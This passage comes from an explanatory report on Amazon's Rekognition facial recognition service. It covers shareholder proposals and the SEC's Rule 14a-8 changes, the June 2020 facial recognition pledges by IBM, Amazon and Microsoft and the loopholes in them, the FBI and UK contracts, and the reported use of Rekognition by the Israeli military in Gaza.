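Part of the explanation is that shareholders were turning against such proposals in general. Support for a report on warehouse conditions fell from 44% in 2022 to about 30% in 2024, and support for one on packaging fell from 49% to just under 30%. In the 2024 results, reported in GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting*, no proposal did much better than 30%, so support for the Rekognition study, which Harrington had proposed again in a text published by ICCR (2024), must have fallen too.

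But support for the due diligence report fell by well over half, far more than support for the requests on warehouses and packaging. The wording may have contributed, because the 2024 text accused Israel of running an "apartheid system" with the help of AWS. It also criticised Ring and a biometric database that AWS was to host for the Department of Homeland Security. To vote for the report, investors who wanted to know how Amazon vetted police forces now had to endorse or overlook a position on the war in Gaza.

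By 2025 the comparable proposals were about AI in general. A request for a report on how Amazon oversees the data used in its AI products got 10.8% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*, and one on the human rights risks of AI also got more than 10%. Support for shareholder proposals in general kept falling, to 22% for the warehouse proposal and 13.5% for the packaging one, GeekWire (2025) reported.

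### How a proposal on AI sales was kept off the ballot in 2026

Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a company may leave a proposal off its ballot if earlier proposals on substantially the same subject received too little support. The SEC used to require 3% support after one vote, 6% after two and 10% after three, but it raised those thresholds to 5%, 15% and 25%. The 16.8% support for the due diligence report would have met any of the old thresholds, but it fell short of the 25% now required for a subject that shareholders have already voted on three times.

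Amazon relied on this rule in January 2026, when it told the SEC that it would omit a new proposal from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies. The Societies wanted the board to report on whether Amazon's sales of AI and cloud services matched its principles for responsible AI. As examples of a mismatch, they cited a cloud contract with Israel, whose military had reportedly used AWS, the databases that AWS hosts for US immigration enforcement, and Ring's announcement that it would add facial recognition to its cameras. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* gives the proposal's full text, which does not mention Rekognition.

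Amazon's lawyer argued that the proposal shared the "same substantive concerns" as the earlier ones, including the one that won 16.8% of the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). The argument was reasonable, since the 2024 text had also named Israel, Homeland Security and Ring. Grogan-Fenn thought the SEC's staff might well have accepted it.

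The SEC staff never considered the argument. In November 2025 they had announced that they would stop ruling on most such requests for the 2026 season, citing a backlog after a long government shutdown and the guidance already available (SEC, 2025). A company could still ask for a letter saying that the SEC would not object, but the staff based these letters solely on the company's own account. Amazon received such a letter for this proposal on 30 January.

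By 10 February Amazon was set to exclude at least seven proposals from critics on both sides, including an Oklahoma endowment that opposed diversity policies. The ballot that May had four shareholder proposals, judging from the list in Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon.com Inc (AMZN) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), compared with 18 in 2023. SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups urged shareholders to vote against four directors in protest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026).

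On 14 August 2026 the SEC's staff stopped answering these requests altogether. ICCR said investors could still vote against directors, sue, or present a proposal from the floor of the annual meeting. A floor proposal is a poor substitute for a place on the ballot. In 2022, an Amazon worker's floor proposal on productivity quotas and surveillance won 0.2% of the vote, while the ballot proposal on warehouse conditions won 44%.

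A month later, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The SEC (2026) argued that the rule exceeded the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' governing documents should determine which proposals shareholders vote on. No state requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Unless states act, abolishing the rule would let Amazon's management decide whether its shareholders see another proposal like Harrington's.

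## What did Amazon, Microsoft and IBM give up in June 2020, and did it last?

On 25 May 2020, a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, by kneeling on his neck for almost nine minutes. Two weeks of intense protests against police brutality followed, according to ITPro's *Amazon halts police use of its facial recognition tech*. Democrats in Congress proposed a police reform bill, which Michigan Public (2020) said would limit federal officers' use of facial recognition and ban it on body cameras. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on facial recognition.

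Amazon and Microsoft still had those limits in their published terms in mid-2026, but the limits don't cover federal agencies or armies. IBM's promise was the broadest of the three, yet the company later built a face-matching system for British police and immigration officers.

### What each company promised

IBM went first, in a letter to Congress from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna. He wrote that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software and opposed any use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM would stop selling and updating these products but would support existing clients as needed, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). A representative told Axios that the company had made the decision over several months. The protests therefore probably did not prompt IBM to consider leaving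 the business, though they may have influenced when it announced its exit.

Two days later, Amazon published a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. It exempted organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children, including Marinus Analytics.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at an online event the next day that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

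| Company | What it stopped | Customers affected | How long | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Sales of general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | All, but existing clients kept support | No end date | None |
| Amazon | Use of its facial recognition technology | Police | One year | None |
| Microsoft | Sales of facial recognition | US police departments | Until Congress acts | A national law grounded in human rights |

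Microsoft gave up the least at the time, since Smith said it had no US police customers for this software. Amazon had some, though Washington County had been paying it no more than $12 a month. IBM gave up a product line, but only of "general purpose" software, so it could still build a system for a particular client.

Smith also gave a good argument against relying on promises like his. If every responsible company left the market, he said, police would buy from less scrupulous ones, which would serve neither the country nor its Black citizens. He wanted Congress to act and had been asking for legislation for two years. A Washington state bill that borrowed heavily from his proposals had already failed twice. Activists wanted stricter laws, including outright bans.

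### What Amazon's pause covers

In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely without explaining why, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. Amazon has never said what would lead it to end the moratorium.

Amazon's announcement referred simply to "police use". The moratorium in the current AWS service terms, updated in May 2026, is narrower. It covers use of the face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations" and exempts searches for missing persons. Police may therefore still use Rekognition to find guns or cars in a video, estimate the age of a face, or look for a missing child.

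Amazon adopted this narrower wording within 16 days of announcing the pause on 10 June 2020. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms and found no mention of the moratorium on 24 June, but by 26 June the terms included it, along with the phrase about criminal investigations. Amazon can therefore fairly say that it has not relaxed the rule since, though anyone who read only the announcement would have expected a broader one.

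The terms do not define "police department". They do define "Law Enforcement Agency", as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, and they set rules for such agencies when they use face matching in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties.
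- The agency must train its staff to operate the system and interpret its results.
- Sustained surveillance of a particular person requires an independent review, such as a court order, except in emergencies.
- The agency must tell the public how it uses facial recognition.

These rules would have little purpose if the pause covered every law enforcement agency, though Amazon may have kept them for when the pause ends. More likely, the pause leaves federal agencies such as the FBI free to use face matching. ICE's deportation work also seems to fall outside the pause, because ICE is a federal agency and deportation is a civil matter in US law.

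The rules are better safeguards than the general acceptable-use policy that Matt Wood cited in 2018. The last rule resembles the employees' demand for transparency, but it puts the duty on the agency rather than Amazon. The rules set no minimum similarity threshold, even though AWS has recommended 99% for public safety since 2018.

### The FBI project

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in the Justice Department's published inventory of its AI projects. According to the inventory, the FBI was starting Project Tyr, in which it would customise Rekognition to review images and videos for "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information".

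Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, whether the company had blocked the FBI from the face functions, and whether local police could use those functions through the FBI. A spokesperson replied that Rekognition had many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI "violating the moratorium in any way". The spokesperson did not say whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face functions. The FBI declined to comment.

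Amazon was right that the inventory did not show a breach. Rekognition's functions are separate, and searching for weapons requires different permissions from analysing faces. The inventory mostly described searching for objects, though "other identifying information" could include faces. Even if the FBI did match faces, Amazon could answer that the bureau is not a police department, so this use would not formally break the moratorium.

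Charles Forrest, a former employee, made a more direct accusation in a British lawsuit, alleging that Amazon broke its promise by selling Rekognition's biometric services to UK law enforcement. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denied this and said it did not let police use face comparison. If Forrest was right, the sales would be more serious than Project Tyr, because the terms do not limit the moratorium to American police.

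### Microsoft tightened its rules

Microsoft's 2020 promise concerned its own sales, but its terms now also cover what its customers do. *Transparency note*, in a June 2026 version, bars customers from using facial recognition in Microsoft's Azure cloud services "by or for" a US police department. Customers must accept this condition when they set up the service. A contractor that bought the software and ran searches for the police would therefore break Microsoft's terms.

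In June 2022 Microsoft also began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition and gave existing customers a year to obtain approval, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. At the same time, it withdrew software that guessed sensitive attributes from faces.

Microsoft added rules in May 2024 for Azure OpenAI, the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Quartz reported that the new code of conduct banned facial recognition by or for US police. It also barred law enforcement anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. These include body cameras and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. In a 2023 report, Microsoft said it had turned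 down a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on such cameras.

These rules have gaps too. The worldwide ban covers mobile cameras, so it may not stop a foreign police force from using fixed ones. In 2023 Microsoft wrote on its website that the ban in its face service applied to "state or local police", which leaves out the FBI and ICE, much as Amazon's wording does. Still, Microsoft added restrictions after 2020, and Congress has not passed the law that Smith set as a condition for resuming sales.

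### IBM and the British Home Office

In August 2020, about two months after its letter, IBM had a £7 million contract with the Home Office, the British ministry in charge of policing and immigration, for a platform that would let officers search several law enforcement databases. The searches would use the biometric algorithm of the existing Police National Database, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. IBM was supplying the platform, so the contract did not clearly contradict its letter.

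A month later, IBM called for export controls on facial recognition. It said systems that compare one face with many stored ones were the most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling and similar abuses.

In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office to build a system of that type. According to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, the platform would match fingerprints first, then faces for immigration purposes, and finally provide "facial matching for law enforcement".

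IBM denied any conflict with its promise. A spokesman said the company still did not sell general-purpose facial recognition, the platform was not used for mass surveillance, and it could not take in video, which scanning a crowd would usually require. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International responded that all one-to-many systems were incompatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling them.

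The spokesman's point about video matters, because such a system does not scan passers-by as Orlando's did. But it has the same use that Washington County made of Rekognition, which Amazon suspended. By selling a custom system, IBM kept to the wording of its letter while taking on work in Britain that its announcement had led many people to think it was giving up.

IBM may not supply the software that compares the faces. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) concerns an algorithm from the biometrics company Idemia that the ministry intends to use in a new national face-matching service. If that service is part of the same programme, as it appears to be, IBM is building the system around another company's algorithm.

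IBM has also removed Krishna's letter from its website. TechSpot used archived pages to date the removal to early 2022, more than a year before the larger contract. The removal does not prove that IBM had changed its policy, and its spokesman was still citing the commitment in 2023.

### The reported use by the Israeli military

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud to use Rekognition in the early months of the war in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises the investigation, which relied on leaked documents and interviews with military sources. The photographs reportedly came from a department called Rolling Stone, which keeps a large database of pictures of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

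Neither the IDF nor AWS denied the upload. The IDF told the Post that it would not discuss its contracts. AWS told the Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud and would not discuss a customer without that customer's consent.

The evidence for the upload is much better than the evidence about what followed. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary that credits the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. The Post wrote that the army reportedly used Rekognition to identify both hostages and people suspected of terrorism. Truzman (2026), writing for the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, disputes the claim about suspects in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*. He says the Guardian linked Rekognition only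 to the search for hostages and used the more general term "facial recognition technology" when writing about suspects.

Truzman also points out that an earlier New York Times report of civilians wrongly flagged as militants concerned software from the Israeli company Corsight, not Rekognition. He asks whether soldiers treated a match as a lead to verify or as enough to detain someone. The answer matters because the gallery is so large. At the worst rate in iBeta's tests, searching for one face among 3.5 million would produce about four false matches on average, even with good photographs. The army's threshold is unknown, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

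The use described in the report would not breach Amazon's moratorium, which applies to police departments and not armies. Some of it would resemble the use that Amazon exempted. In October 2023, Israeli volunteers used Rekognition to identify some 60 people missing after the Hamas attack, according to Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead*.

AWS's reply about visibility does not rule out that Amazon knew about the project, even if it could not inspect it. According to the Post, Rolling Stone notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. Limited visibility would also make the moratorium at home harder to enforce. Amazon can see that a customer is a police department, but if it cannot see what customers run, it has no obvious way to tell whether officers are looking for a missing person or a burglary suspect.

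### The petition of November 2026

A campaign group called Amazon Worker Intifada responded to the report with a petition to the company. One of its organisers is Ahmed Shahrour, a Palestinian software engineer whom Amazon had fired. The petition had 248 workers' signatures by 20 November, and a separate version for the public had 548, according to Saunders (2026), in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*, an article on an antifascist news site. It made three demands:

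1. Amazon should stop selling facial recognition to Israel.
2. It should investigate how customers, including the Israeli government and ICE, use Rekognition in breach of human rights law and AWS's own policy.
3. It should not retaliate against workers who discuss the report or the petition on company platforms.

The first demand may conflict with Project Nimbus, the contract under which Amazon and Google have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. EFF, the digital rights group, notes that the contract reportedly forbids the companies from denying service to particular government bodies, including the military. The second demand assumes breaches that an investigation would have to establish, but Amazon could investigate without dropping any customer. Shareholders had asked for something similar in their proposals on customer due diligence.

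The group called the moratorium a "bone" that Amazon threw to its critics while selling Rekognition to bigger customers, and said that ICE and the FBI were not covered. The moratorium's terms support the claim about coverage, and the FBI did become a customer, but the group offered no evidence for its accusation about Amazon's motives. Saunders also states as fact that soldiers at checkpoints used Rekognition to match people against Rolling Stone's photographs, which goes further than the Jerusalem Post's account.

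Shahrour said that workers had delivered these demands three times before, with as many as 1,700 taking part in 2023, and that Amazon had done nothing.

### What happened around the promises

Smith's warning about who would serve the market was sound. Police did not need any of the three companies to search for faces. By early 2020 Clearview AI was already selling hundreds of law enforcement agencies a system built on photographs scraped from millions of websites, according to The Next Web's *IBM won’t develop facial recognition tech for mass surveillance anymore*. The Louisiana search that put Randal Reid in jail in 2022, two years after the three announcements, used Clearview.

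Amazon, meanwhile, added facial recognition to its Ring cameras so that they could identify familiar visitors at people's front doors. The moratorium does not affect this, since it restricts police use of Rekognition, not what Amazon sells to households.

From 30 April 2026, AWS stopped offering new customers Rekognition's streaming video feature, which analyses live footage, and its bulk image analysis. Accounts that had used them in the previous year kept access. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* gives no reason beyond "careful consideration", and it directs customers to analyse video by sending individual frames to the image service instead. A new customer can still build something like Orlando's system this way, but with more work.

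Congress passed no general federal law on facial recognition in the year that Amazon gave it, and the United States still had none by December 2026. That September, a group of lawmakers revived a bill for a moratorium on biometric surveillance. It would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress for their biometric systems, according to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. The requirement would cover the FBI and ICE, which the companies' promises leave free to use facial recognition.
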